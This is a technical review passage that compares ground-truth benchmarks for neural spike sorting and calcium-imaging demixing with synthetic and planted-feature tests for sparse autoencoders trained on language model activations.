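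The existing results give some reason for concern. The standard Temporal SAE identified parts of speech, which change with nearly every word, about as well as other SAEs did. Its part-of-speech accuracy fell by 0.10 when Bhalla and colleagues drew the pairs from a wider stretch of text, and by 0.08 when they increased the high-level group from 20% to 50% of the latents. Both changes raised accuracy in identifying the question by about as much. However, parts of speech are common, and a rare event would have less influence on training.

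Explained variance is unlikely to reveal such a loss, because an event on one token in ten thousand contributes almost nothing to the average. A better test would insert brief events at known positions and compare the same architecture with and without its temporal loss term, with the same number of entries available to the decoder. It would count how often some latent fires on the correct token and measure how much of the event's direction remains in the reconstruction error. The events should include ones that matter to an auditor, such as a single word that triggers hidden behaviour.

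## How neuroscientists obtain ground truth for their separation methods

Neuroscientists have three ways to obtain ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the true sources and when they were active. They can insert known events into real data, record one neuron with a second instrument, or simulate the whole recording. Inserting known events is already routine in spike sorting. The three methods differ in how many neurons have known activity and in how closely the data resemble an ordinary recording.

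### A second instrument on the same neuron

In a paired recording, one instrument records the usual mixture while another records a single neuron from so close that its spikes are unmistakable. When electrodes record the mixture, the second instrument is usually a fine glass pipette that touches or enters the cell. Researchers run the sorter on the mixture alone and compare its output with the spikes the pipette recorded.

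Bringing the probe and the pipette to the same cell is difficult because the experimenters cannot see it. Neto, Lopes and colleagues (2016), in *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings*, mounted the two instruments on opposite sides of a frame. They moved each tip in turn to the centre of a microscope image above the brain and set that point as the origin for both motors. A software correction then reduced the average disagreement between the two sets of coordinates from about 76 micrometres to about 10. They lowered the probe into the cortex first, followed by the pipette, whose tip was 1 to 4 micrometres wide. When a rise in the pipette's electrical resistance showed that it was approaching a cell membrane, they attached it with gentle suction.

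This work yielded 23 neurons within 200 micrometres of the probe, from 11 anaesthetised rats. Even a successful pairing may not give a usable test, because the neuron's spikes may be too weak at the probe. *A Study of Deep Clustering in Spike Sorting* (2025) describes a similar data set in which experimenters targeted 43 neurons. Only 21 produced clear spikes on the probe, and 10 of those had spikes above 50 microvolts.

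Everything in a paired recording is real, including the background. But the pipette usually identifies only one neuron, so researchers cannot tell whether the sorter's other units are mistakes or neurons that the pipette did not touch. Pachitariu and colleagues also object that existing paired recordings are very short and come from anaesthetised animals. Longer recordings from awake animals are harder to sort because they contain more firing and more electrode movement. However, *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* (Magland, Jun and colleagues, 2020) included 29 paired recordings from awake mice, lasting between 1 and 36 minutes.

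Paired data are scarce in calcium imaging too. *Neural anatomy and optical microscopy (NAOMi) simulation for evaluating calcium imaging methods* (Song, Gauthier and colleagues, 2021) notes that these data favour cells that are in focus, fire often and glow brightly. A demixing method could do well on such cells and still miss dim ones.

### Known spikes in a real recording

To make hybrid data, researchers take a real recording and add the spikes of extra neurons at times they choose. Suppose one channel reads 3, −2, 1 and 4 microvolts over four samples, and the added neuron's waveform is (−40, 20). A spike at the second sample changes the readings to 3, −42, 21 and 4. The recording still contains its original noise and the spikes of all the real neurons nearby.

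Buccino and colleagues automated this procedure. For each recording, their software draws ten waveforms from a library of earlier recordings, scales them to between 50 and 200 microvolts, and adds each one at random times, about 15 times a second. If the probe moved relative to the tissue, the software estimates that movement and shifts the added spikes to match.

They add only ten neurons because a larger number would change the recording they are trying to preserve. Each added neuron creates more overlapping spikes and raises the background activity for all the others. In one of their sessions, sorting produced about 760 units per probe, so ten more neurons would be an increase of about 1%. To get enough data, they repeat the procedure five times on each recording, with new neurons each time. With 36 recordings from one type of probe and 60 from another, this gives 4,800 known neurons.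 Every repetition requires sorting the whole recording again, which takes a lot of computing time. They estimate that comparing two sorters this way would take about 71 days on one workstation. Spreading the work over many machines reduced it to 26 hours.

The added neurons are simpler than real ones. They fire at random, independently of their neighbours, and Buccino and colleagues did not match the waveforms to the brain region of the recording. A more basic bias is that each waveform must come from a neuron that someone has already isolated.

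This bias is especially clear in the hybrid test that Pachitariu and colleagues made for Kilosort4. They chose three recordings with very little drift, ran Kilosort4 on them, and selected well-isolated units from its output. They then added the waveforms of 100 of these units to each recording, eight recording sites away from where they had found them. Kilosort4 scored best on the resulting 300 neurons, but the test could not include any type of neuron that Kilosort4 cannot isolate. Pachitariu and colleagues acknowledge that hybrid data depend on finding the neurons first. Their data were more realistic than the later pipeline's in one respect, because the added neurons fired more when activity around them rose.

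### Simulating the whole recording

A simulator makes every neuron known. Buccino and Einevoll (2020), in *MEArec*, describe a widely applicable one for electrodes, which works in two stages:

1. The software stimulates detailed models of individual cells and stores the electrical currents that flow through their membranes during a spike. It places each cell at many random positions and angles around a model of the probe, and calculates the voltage that the spike would produce at every electrode. This gives a library of waveforms.
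2. The software selects waveforms from the library, combines them with random spike times, and adds noise.

The second stage can also make spikes smaller and wider during a rapid burst, or move the neurons relative to the probe. Separate random seeds control the spike times, the choice of waveforms and the noise, so a researcher can raise the noise while keeping every spike the same, which is impossible in a living brain. One example recording has 60 neurons on 128 electrodes.

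MEArec comes with 13 cell models, all from one layer of the cortex, although users can add others. Buccino and Einevoll say it is an open question how realistically simulations can reproduce real recordings. One study that used a biophysical simulation reported that Kilosort2 produced many false units. Pachitariu and colleagues later compared the simulated waveforms with those in a real recording and found that the simulated ones were outside the range of real neurons. They also ran the simulation at double speed, which halves the length of each spike, and concluded that the unrealistic waveforms explained the false units. They developed Kilosort, so they had an interest in this conclusion, but anyone can compare the waveforms again.

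For imaging, the NAOMi simulator of Song and colleagues simulates both a block of brain tissue and the microscope recording of it. It lays down blood vessels, places cell bodies between them, and grows the cells' branches. It then generates spikes, converts them into calcium levels and then into brightness, and calculates how the tissue scatters the microscope's light. The simulated microscope scans the block line by line, with small brain movements and random variation in the number of photons detected.

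Song and colleagues compared a simulated video with one recorded in mouse visual cortex. The simulated block measured 500 × 500 × 100 micrometres, which would hold about 2,300 neurons at the density they cite for mouse cortex. The two videos had similar distributions of pixel brightness, similar spatial detail, and similar numbers of principal components. However, two videos could match in all of these respects and still differ in how hard their cells are to separate.

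Users can make the simulation smaller or supply their own spikes. *Decontaminate Traces From Fluorescence Calcium Imaging Videos Using Targeted Non-negative Matrix Factorization* used ten two-minute videos with 200 neurons in each volume. *Improved inference of latent neural states from calcium imaging data* (2025) imposed its own spike times. It obtained each cell's true outline by scanning the volume without noise and with only that cell switched on. Fitting those outlines to the ordinary noisy video by least squares shows how well a method could do if it found every cell perfectly. Song and colleagues compared several demixing algorithms with this kind of estimate. The algorithms recovered strong activity about as well as the estimate did, but produced more false positives.

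A simulator can only contain what its designers thought to include. Song and colleagues warn that simple simulations often generate data from the model they are supposed to test. A simulated video in which calcium fades at a fixed rate and the noise is Gaussian would satisfy the assumptions of OASIS exactly, so a good score on it would be little evidence that OASIS works on real calcium signals. NAOMi avoids the most obvious form of this problem by simulating the tissue and the microscope, which the demixing algorithms don't model.

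### Scoring a unit against a known neuron

Suppose a neuron fired 1,000 times, and the sorter's unit for it contains 900 of those spikes plus 50 that the neuron did not produce. A spike counts as matched if it falls within 1 millisecond of a true spike in SpikeForest, or within 0.2 milliseconds in the two later benchmarks.

| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | matched / (matched + missed) | 900/1,000 = 0.90 |
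| Precision | matched / (matched + false) | 900/950 = 0.947 |
| F1 | 2 × matched / (2 × matched + missed + false) | 1,800/1,950 = 0.923 |
| Accuracy | matched / (matched + missed + false) | 900/1,050 = 0.857 |
| Kilosort4's score | recall + precision − 1 | 0.847 |

Accuracy here excludes the moments when the neuron and the unit are both silent, which accuracy in machine learning usually includes. Counting them would make the score useless for rare events. In a ten-minute recording divided into milliseconds, a unit that never fired would match this neuron 99.8% of the time.

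Machine learning researchers often report F1, while spike-sorting benchmarks usually report accuracy. For a single unit, one can convert between them exactly. Let m be the number of matched spikes and e the number of errors of both kinds. Then

F1 = 2m / (2m + e)

2 − F1 = (2m + 2e) / (2m + e)

F1 / (2 − F1) = m / (m + e) = accuracy

In the example, 0.923/1.077 is 0.857. An F1 of 0.9 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.82, so a sorter and a sparse autoencoder with the same reported number may differ in quality. Converting an average F1 does not give the average accuracy. Two units with F1 scores of 1 and 0.5 have accuracies of 1 and 0.33, which average 0.67, but converting their average F1 of 0.75 gives 0.60.

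All three benchmarks also need a rule for matching units to neurons. Magland and colleagues matched each known neuron to the unit with the highest accuracy. This rule ignores the other units, so a sorter could add hundreds of spurious ones without lowering its score. Researchers can count the spurious units in a full simulation, but not in a paired recording, where the other neurons are unknown.

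### SpikeForest

Before 2020, most comparisons of spike sorters appeared in papers that introduced a new sorter, and its developers chose the data. Magland and colleagues ran ten sorters on 650 recordings from eleven laboratories, with about 35,000 known neurons in total. Only 174 of the recordings were original paired recordings, each with one known neuron, so almost all of the known neurons came from simulations.

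They measured a neuron's signal strength as the height of its average spike on the electrode where it is largest, divided by the noise on that electrode. Their main comparison included only neurons with a ratio above 8. No sorter was best everywhere, but four were often among the most accurate:

| Sorter | Data sets where it was among the most accurate, of 13 | Further findings |
|---|---|---|
| SpyKING CIRCUS | 10 | Ranked much lower by the number of neurons recovered with an accuracy above 0.8 at any signal strength |
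| IronClust | 8 | Especially strong on simulations and drifting recordings |
| KiloSort2 | 6 | Stayed accurate for some weak neurons, but crashed often |
| MountainSort4 | 6 | Did well with only one or four electrodes |

Which sorter looks best depends on how the results are summarized. SpyKING CIRCUS did well on average for strong neurons, but another sorter accurately sorted more neurons.

In SpikeForest's paired recordings, most sorters had much lower precision than recall, meaning that their units contained many spikes from other sources. In its simulations, precision was often higher than recall. Magland and colleagues took this difference as a sign that the simulations did not yet reproduce the firing and noise of real recordings. A developer who relied on simulations alone might have worked on finding more spikes when false ones were the bigger problem in real data.

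One set of paired data contained only 15 neurons, of which only 11 were strong enough for any sorter to find. If a sorter wrongly split or merged one of them, its average accuracy could change by 0.05, enough to decide which sorter came first.

All of SpikeForest's data were public, and several developers used them to improve their sorters, so sorters might get better at the benchmark without getting better in the laboratory. Magland and colleagues thought this effect would be small, because it is hard to overfit a few dozen settings to 650 varied recordings. According to Buccino and colleagues, SpikeForest no longer covered recent sorters by 2026, so its rankings are now mainly of historical interest.

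### Moving probes and newer sorters

Electrode movement alters a neuron's recorded waveform but was rare in the paired recordings, so Pachitariu and colleagues simulated it. To learn how movement changes waveforms, they searched more than 500 real recordings and found 11 in which the probe had drifted by at least 40 micrometres. They used these 11 to measure the waveforms of 597 units at successive depths.

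Each simulation lasted 45 minutes and contained 600 known neurons, with another 600 weaker sources as background. The movements followed patterns from real recordings:

| Condition | Simulated movement |
|---|---|
| None | No movement |
| Medium | Slow drift over a range of about 9 micrometres |
| High | Slow drift over a range of about 28 micrometres |
| Fast | Medium drift plus 300 brief jolts of 10 micrometres |
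| Step | Slight drift plus a sudden shift of 30 micrometres halfway through |

They also repeated the step condition for a probe with a different arrangement of electrodes. A neuron counted as found if its score exceeded 0.8. Kilosort4 generally found 80 to 90% of the neurons, while IronClust, the best sorter from outside the Kilosort family, found about 50%. SpyKING CIRCUS and MountainSort4 did about as well as IronClust when there was little or no slow drift, but far worse when there was more. This difference was less clear in SpikeForest's drifting recordings.

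Because they knew every neuron in the simulation, Pachitariu and colleagues could also check for spurious units. Kilosort4 produced roughly 50 to 100 units that looked like good neurons but matched none of the simulated ones, about as many as the other sorters did. They then switched off parts of Kilosort4 one at a time. Removing drift correction or the step that separates overlapping spikes made the results substantially worse. Treating the whole probe as moving together made almost no difference, although different parts of it moved differently in the simulation. They suggest that later steps can repair some of the errors left by earlier ones.

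These results are strong, but they come from Kilosort4's developers, who used waveforms from neurons that an earlier version of Kilosort had found. The hybrid pipeline of Buccino and colleagues provides a separate test. Of its 4,800 known neurons, Kilosort4 matched 3,652 (76%) with an accuracy of at least 0.2, and Kilosort2.5 matched 3,046 (63%). Kilosort4's advantage was largest for neurons with a signal strength below 10. When both sorters found the same neuron, Kilosort4 tended to recover more of its spikes but also included slightly more false ones. Kilosort4 also took almost twice as long to run.

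Kilosort4 outperformed its predecessor on both benchmarks, but it did better in its developers' simulation than in the hybrid data. It found 80 to 90% of neurons in the simulation under a demanding standard, and 76% in the hybrid data under a very lenient one. The hybrid neurons may have been weaker on average, so the gap does not show that either benchmark is wrong. However, a laboratory cannot use either percentage to predict what share of its own neurons Kilosort4 will find.

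Buccino and colleagues also used the pipeline to test whether compressing recordings to about a seventh of their size harms the sorting. The number of matched neurons fell from 3,612 to 3,405, and Kilosort4 still did better on the most compressed data than Kilosort2.5 did on the original data. With the same sorter and settings but a different random choice of added neurons, the earlier comparison found 3,652 matched neurons rather than 3,612. A difference of 40 between two sorters would therefore mean little, but the gap of 606 between Kilosort4 and Kilosort2.5 is much too large to be explained by the random choice of neurons.

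### Human annotation as a substitute

When known spikes are unavailable, researchers sometimes ask people to mark the neurons. NeuroFinder, a calcium-imaging benchmark, supplies videos with hand-drawn outlines. *Fast and accessible morphology-free functional fluorescence imaging analysis* (2026) applies GraFT, a method that does not rely on cell shapes, to one of these videos. It also uses NAOMi to test how video compression affects GraFT.

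An algorithm's agreement with such outlines is a weaker standard than agreement with known spikes, because the annotators see the same noisy video as the algorithm and have no independent information about when a cell fired. Song and colleagues add that annotators may overlook neurons that are dim or rarely active.

Annotators who agree with each other can still all make the same mistake. If a video contains 100 neurons, 30 of them dim, two annotators might each outline only the 70 bright ones and agree completely. An algorithm that found all 100 neurons would then get a precision of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.82 against their outlines, while one that found only the bright neurons would get a perfect score. Adding a third annotator who also missed the dim neurons would not help.

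SpikeForest gives an example of how human labels can change a ranking. One set of recordings had no ground truth, only the results of three people who had sorted the spikes by hand. Klusta, an older sorter, recovered more units with an accuracy above 0.8 on this set than any other sorter, though it was substantially less accurate than the others on most of the remaining data. MountainSort4 had the highest average accuracy on the hand-sorted set, but its developers had used the same data source while designing it.

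### Rules for a careful benchmark

The first rule is to use several kinds of ground truth and report the results for each separately. They have different weaknesses, so a sorter that does well on all of them is less likely to be exploiting a flaw in one. When the results conflict, as precision and recall did in SpikeForest, the conflict can show what a simulation has left out. A single average over all 35,000 neurons would have hidden this conflict, because the paired neurons made up only about 0.5% of them.

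Researchers should also split scores by signal strength. Suppose a sorter finds 95% of neurons with strong signals and 30% of those with weak ones. It will find 82% overall if four fifths of the neurons have strong signals, but 43% if four fifths have weak ones. The choice of test neurons can therefore affect the result more than the choice of sorter. Pachitariu and colleagues plotted performance against spike size and found that the performance of some sorters depended heavily on it, while Kilosort4's did not.

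Scores also need to be separated by firing rate. If one neuron fires 10,000 times and ten others fire 100 times each, a sorter that finds only the first has recovered 91% of all spikes but just one neuron in eleven. SpikeForest avoided this problem by giving every neuron equal weight. But equal weighting makes the overall score noisier, because a few errors can greatly change the score of a quiet neuron. Five false spikes lower the accuracy of an otherwise perfect unit to 0.80 if the neuron fired 20 times, but only to 0.995 if it fired 1,000 times. Separate scores for quiet and busy neurons show both effects, as would separate scores for rare and common features in a language model.

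Benchmarks also have to account for failed runs. If a sorter crashes on the hardest recordings and the benchmark leaves those out, the sorter's average score goes up. Magland and colleagues instead estimated the missing scores from other sorters' scores on the same recordings, and marked the affected results.

A sorter's result is only meaningful for the version of the code that produced it. Buccino and colleagues warn that small differences in software versions or settings can lead to widely different results, and they treat Kilosort2.5 and Kilosort4 as separate sorters. They list the exact release of each program and run it in a container, a package that includes the software and everything it depends on. Magland and colleagues did the same and also named every data file with a code calculated from its contents, so any change to a file would change its name. Some sorters still give different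 results on repeated runs because of their random seeds. Magland and colleagues had not yet measured this variation, but a benchmark can measure it by running each sorter several times on the same data.

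## Testing language model dictionaries on data with known features

All three kinds of ground truth have a counterpart for language models. A simulator can generate artificial activations from known features, an experimenter can add known features to real activations, and some models have internal variables that their builders chose in advance. Researchers have used simulation far more than the other two. In simulations, common SAEs miss many features even when the data obey the mixing equation exactly.

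### Simulated activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench because earlier simulations were mostly small and specific to one paper, often with fewer than ten features. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and generates each activation in four steps:

1. The generator draws one Gaussian number per feature, with weak correlations between features. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold set by its firing rate. With a rate of 5%, for example, the threshold is 1.64.
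2. Each firing feature gets a strength, on average between 4 and 5.
3. A hierarchy switches some features off. It arranges 10,880 of them into 128 trees, in which a child such as "dog" can fire only with its parent, "animal", and at most one child of the same parent can fire. A child's strength also scales with its parent's.
4. The generator multiplies each remaining strength by its feature's direction and adds up the results, plus a constant vector.

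Step 3 would make the children too rare, so the generator raises their rates beforehand. If "animal" should fire on 10% of samples and "dog" on 1%, step 1 uses a rate of 10% for "dog", because only a tenth of those draws will coincide with "animal". The generator also makes a smaller correction for competition between children. The intended rates range from 40% to 0.05%, and about 34 features are active at once.

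Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on this data, each with 4,096 latents, using 200 million samples per SAE. They matched each latent to the feature closest to it in direction and used F1 to measure how well their firings agreed. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, at about 0.88. Supervised probes, trained on the true firings of the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974. For a single unit, these scores would correspond to spike-sorting accuracies of 0.79 and 0.95. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect common features much more reliably than the SAEs do.

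However, the two averages do not cover the same features. The SAE score is an average over latents, so a feature that no latent matches does not lower it, and 4,096 latents can match at most a quarter of the features. An F1 of 0.88 measures how well the existing latents work, not how many features the SAE missed.

Matching pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but poor F1 and poorly aligned directions. They choose latents one at a time and subtract each before choosing the next, as Kilosort does with spike templates. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well.

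A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of 0.135 with that vector, so subtracting the projection onto it removes about 1.8% of the squared error. Twenty-five such steps remove 37% of the error, even though the directions are meaningless. In 256 dimensions, each step removes about 5.4%, and 25 steps remove 75%. Kilosort has less of this problem because each spike template covers particular channels and has a particular shape in time, so a wrong template usually fits badly.

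Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when features are linear directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the simulation is no harder than reality in other respects. They estimate that the features in SynthSAEBench overlap more than trillions of randomly placed features would at the width of a modern large model. A method can also fail because of a flaw in the test, as when Kilosort2 produced many false units in one biophysical simulation and its developers traced them to unrealistic waveforms. SynthSAEBench does reproduce several patterns from real language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs having good latents but poor reconstruction. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a 2026 audit of SAE evaluation, uses it to check indirect measures of quality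 against ground truth.

The ranking of methods also depends on how crowded the features are. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, a paper with Chanin among its authors, varied the number of dimensions and added a new method, BeFOND. It has no encoder. It estimates the latents through repeated updates in which active latents suppress others that overlap with them. JumpReLU, another method in the comparison, gives each latent its own activation threshold. The table shows the average cosine similarity between paired latents and features:

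| Method, with 4,096 latents | 1,536 dimensions | 768 dimensions | 384 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Matryoshka | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| BatchTopK | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| ReLU with activity penalty | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Matryoshka SAEs score higher than matching pursuit at the benchmark's standard 768 dimensions but lower at 384. At 256 dimensions the gap widens, with Matryoshka SAEs at 0.51 and matching pursuit at 0.68. Matching pursuit's poor reputation therefore depends partly on the benchmark's standard setting. Nobody knows how crowded the features are in a real model, so someone choosing a method for one should look at results across the whole range.

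### Good reconstruction with little recovery

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used simpler but more crowded data, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at once. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the truth. In one version of the data every feature had the same firing rate. In the other, rates ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. The table gives the share of features recovered:

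| SAE | Equal rates | Uneven rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 features | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal rates, the three unsuccessful SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance. With uneven rates, all four explained about 71%, whether they recovered 7% or 43% of the features. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common.

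*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested when an SAE merges a parent feature with a child that never fires without it. The experiment used the original kind of SAE, with ReLU and an activity penalty, on 256 features in 64 dimensions. It varied the share of features in parent-child pairs, the strength of the penalty and the number of latents. Full recovery meant that every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, or an angle of at most about 18 degrees.

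None of the 200 fits reached full recovery, and none merged a pair. Only 215 of 51,200 possible matches met the criterion. The median feature's best latent had a similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings. 256 random directions would give about 0.34, so the SAEs had learned something about the features, but their latents did not represent them individually. Reconstruction was nearly perfect in all fits.

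Plascencia checked two ordinary explanations. Training for twice as long raised the median similarity in the best 256-latent setting only from 0.727 to 0.729. The original runs computed each update from the full data set, which is unusual, so another 3,300 fits used small random batches instead. None of these recovered every feature, although the third with only 128 latents could not have.

### Why the studies disagree

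The recovery rates range from almost zero to nearly 100%, but the experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Korznikov and colleagues | Plascencia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 | 3,200 in 100 | 256 in 64 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 3,200 | 256 or 512 in the main runs |
| Features active at once | 34 | 20 | 4 to 8 |
| Firing rates | Uneven | Equal or uneven | Equal, except for rarer children |
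| Control of sparsity | Several rules, with a target L0 | Several rules, with a target L0 | Fixed penalty, no target L0 |

How sparsity was controlled probably explains most of Plascencia's result. The learned codes averaged 75 to 123 active latents per sample, in a space of only 64 dimensions. With that many active latents, almost any set of directions can reconstruct an activation, so good reconstruction does not require the right ones. Some of these latents may have been barely active, since the count included anything above 10⁻⁸.

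A smaller experiment shows the same effect with L0 under direct control. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy model that represented 22 features well in 8 dimensions, usually with only one or two active. TopK SAEs with 128 latents then gave these results, where recovery requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.90:

| Active latents allowed | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
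|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

Recovery became perfect as reconstruction error grew more than thirtyfold. Choosing among these SAEs by explained variance would have selected the one with the worst recovery.

This does not explain why BatchTopK failed where TopK succeeded, because both had an L0 of 20 in 100 dimensions in that experiment. The true number of active features varied from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. TopK cannot follow this variation as BatchTopK can, so its assumption was less accurate, yet it recovered far more features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves training less room to settle on other solutions. A more accurate prior evidently does not guarantee better recovery, and this caution applies to temporal priors too.

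TopK's advantage may depend on how the other SAEs are trained. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four methods on SynthSAEBench with an L0 of 100, TopK had an average similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. Vafaii and colleagues obtained 0.73 for BatchTopK and 0.76 for Matryoshka in the benchmark's standard 768 dimensions. The two papers used different training settings. They also calculate the average somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Spike sorting had a similar problem before SpikeForest, when developers ran their own comparisons. Ranking SAEs requires the same kind of neutral test, with equal effort spent tuning each method.

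Uneven firing rates lower recovery because a few common features dominate the data. In the uneven version of the data from Korznikov and colleagues, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for about 99%, so learning the remaining 57% would barely improve the reconstruction.

Rare features also take longer to learn. Vafaii and colleagues show that, under ordinary gradient descent, the expected update to an isolated feature's direction is proportional to the feature's firing rate. In SynthSAEBench, the most common feature fires 800 times as often as the rarest, so the rarest would need about 800 times as many updates to correct the same error. BeFOND rescales the updates to compensate. With one latent for every feature, it reached an average F1 of 0.28 on the rarest quarter of features after 1,000 updates. Two versions without the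 full rescaling scored lower even after 100,000 updates. BeFOND learned rare features much faster, but an F1 of 0.28 still indicates poor detection.

Full recovery requires enough latents, but having enough does not guarantee it. Doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 in Plascencia's experiment raised the share of matched features only from 0.1% to 3.6%, and Korznikov and colleagues provided one latent per feature without getting good recovery. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE with enough latents can recover every feature if the features are so sparse that two are almost never active at once, and if no two of their directions point partly the same way. The three arrows in a plane meet the second condition. Bal's toy model comes close to meeting the first, but the three larger experiments, with 4 to 34 active features, do not.

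Simulations can also separate errors in the dictionary from errors in the encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) searched for the best code for each sample separately. This search recovered the sources almost perfectly when it used the true directions. With the directions an SAE had learned, it did no better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of those directions were substantially wrong. In 256 dimensions, BeFOND's average similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.69 when latents could suppress one another during both training and use. This fits the earlier finding if better estimates of the latents matter mainly during training, when they determine how the directions change.

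### Simulating token order

SynthSAEBench draws every activation independently, so it has no token order and cannot test whether a temporal prior helps. A Persistent SAE trained on it would do best with every decay coefficient at zero, and a Temporal SAE would have no meaningful neighbouring activations to compare. TempBench includes artificial tasks with temporal structure, but a version of SynthSAEBench with token order would show whether a temporal prior helps when thousands of features overlap.

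The smallest change would be to let the Gaussian number behind each feature drift from token to token:

gₜ = φgₜ₋₁ + √(1 − φ²) εₜ

Here εₜ is a new Gaussian number with variance 1. The variance of gₜ stays at φ² + (1 − φ²) = 1, so the existing thresholds still give the intended firing rates. But a feature whose number stays close to the threshold would switch on and off rapidly, and it would be hard to set how long the feature typically stays on.

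A switching rule gives direct control. Suppose a feature has firing rate p and, once active, stays active on the next token with probability q. An inactive feature must then switch on with probability

r = p(1 − q) / (1 − p)

to keep the overall rate at p. The average run lasts 1/(1 − q) tokens, and the autocorrelation at lag τ is (q − r)^τ. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.95, runs last 20 tokens on average, r is about 0.0005, and the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.95. Setting q equal to p makes the tokens independent again.

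To make the sequences more realistic, most features should be brief and a few should last for tens of tokens or more, to match the measurements on Gemma 2 2B. Child features should stop when their parent features do. Nested spans would add the long-range dependence that a single switching rule lacks. Some features should depend on the whole text, so that a method cannot pass just by recognising which document a token came from.

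The simulator should also include features that stop abruptly, features that fade and features that last one token. If every feature faded at a fixed rate, the data would match the assumptions of a Persistent SAE exactly. Its success would then be uninformative, as OASIS's success is on simulated calcium data with a fixed decay rate. To check whether the simulated sequences are realistic, researchers could train standard SAEs on them and compare the persistence of the latents with that of latents from SAEs trained on real activations. Luo and colleagues have already measured the latter for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

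Shuffling the tokens within each simulated text would provide a control, because it changes their order but not their activations. If a temporal SAE outperforms a standard one by as much on shuffled text as on the original, its advantage does not come from token order.

### Planting features in real activations

To make hybrid data for an SAE, an experimenter would add a known direction d to real activations on chosen tokens:

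x′ₜ = xₜ + aₜd

where aₜ is the planted strength and is zero on most tokens. This does not appear to be an established test. *SharedSAE* (2026) includes a check with planted concepts, but the data around them are synthetic too. A planted-feature test would fill the gap between simulations, whose background is artificial, and real activations, whose features are unknown. The design below follows the spike-sorting pipelines.

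The experimenter would plant the features before training the SAE, because a dictionary trained without them is unlikely to contain their directions. Ten features that each fire on 1% of tokens would add an average of only 0.1 active features per token, so the background would hardly change. As with hybrid recordings, repeating the procedure with new features would build up a large enough sample, but each repetition would require training a new SAE.

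Random directions would be too easy to separate. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of less than 0.1 with even the closest of 16,384 latents. Some planted directions should therefore overlap with an existing latent by a chosen amount. For a similarity of 0.3 with a latent's direction u, one can use

d = 0.3u + 0.954v

where v is a random direction perpendicular to u and all three have length one. The latent should come from a different kind of SAE than the one under test. Copying directions from the SAE's own dictionary would repeat the bias in Kilosort4's hybrid test, which included only neurons that Kilosort4 could already isolate.

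Strength needs a scale that accounts for the background. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the original activations, then

s = a √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

is the number of standard deviations by which the planted feature shifts the best linear readout. This is the counterpart of a spike's height relative to noise. Suppose the background is Gaussian and s = 4. Even with the true direction and the best threshold, F1 can reach only about 0.85 for a feature that fires on 1% of tokens, and about 0.55 for one that fires on 0.01%, because false alarms on the many other tokens outweigh the rare true firings. Every score should therefore appear beside that of a supervised probe on the same activations. An F1 of 0.5 might be close to the limit for one feature and a serious failure for another.

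The planted features should fire at rates from perhaps 1 in 100 tokens to 1 in 100,000. At the lowest rate, 50 million training tokens would contain 500 examples. Some features should fire at random and others only in a particular context, such as legal text. The contextual ones are more like real features, and they test whether the SAE merges a planted feature with the concept that accompanies it.

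An experimenter could test a temporal prior by arranging the same number of active tokens in three ways: as isolated tokens, as runs of 20 that end abruptly, and as runs that fade. Training the same SAE with and without its temporal term would show which arrangements the prior helps and which it harms. The isolated tokens would test the earlier concern that the prior hides brief events.

Scoring has to check both whether a latent's direction matches a feature and whether the latent fires when that feature is present. Bal found that a latent can match a feature's direction and still never fire when the feature is present. This happened for 17 of 22 matched features in a poor SAE and for 2 of 22 in a good one. One cause is that matching commonly ignores the sign of the cosine similarity. If a model represents two features as v and −v, a latent along v appears to match both perfectly, but with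 ReLU it can fire only for the first. In the poor SAE, latents also failed to fire because only a limited number can be active at once and other latents took those places.

A planted feature should therefore count as found only if a latent of its own has a high positive similarity with d and fires on the right tokens. The share of the planted signal left in the reconstruction error is the average of dᵀ(x′ − x̂′) on those tokens minus its average on the other tokens, all divided by a. Training a second SAE from the same seed on the original activations would show whether a similar latent would have appeared without the planted feature.

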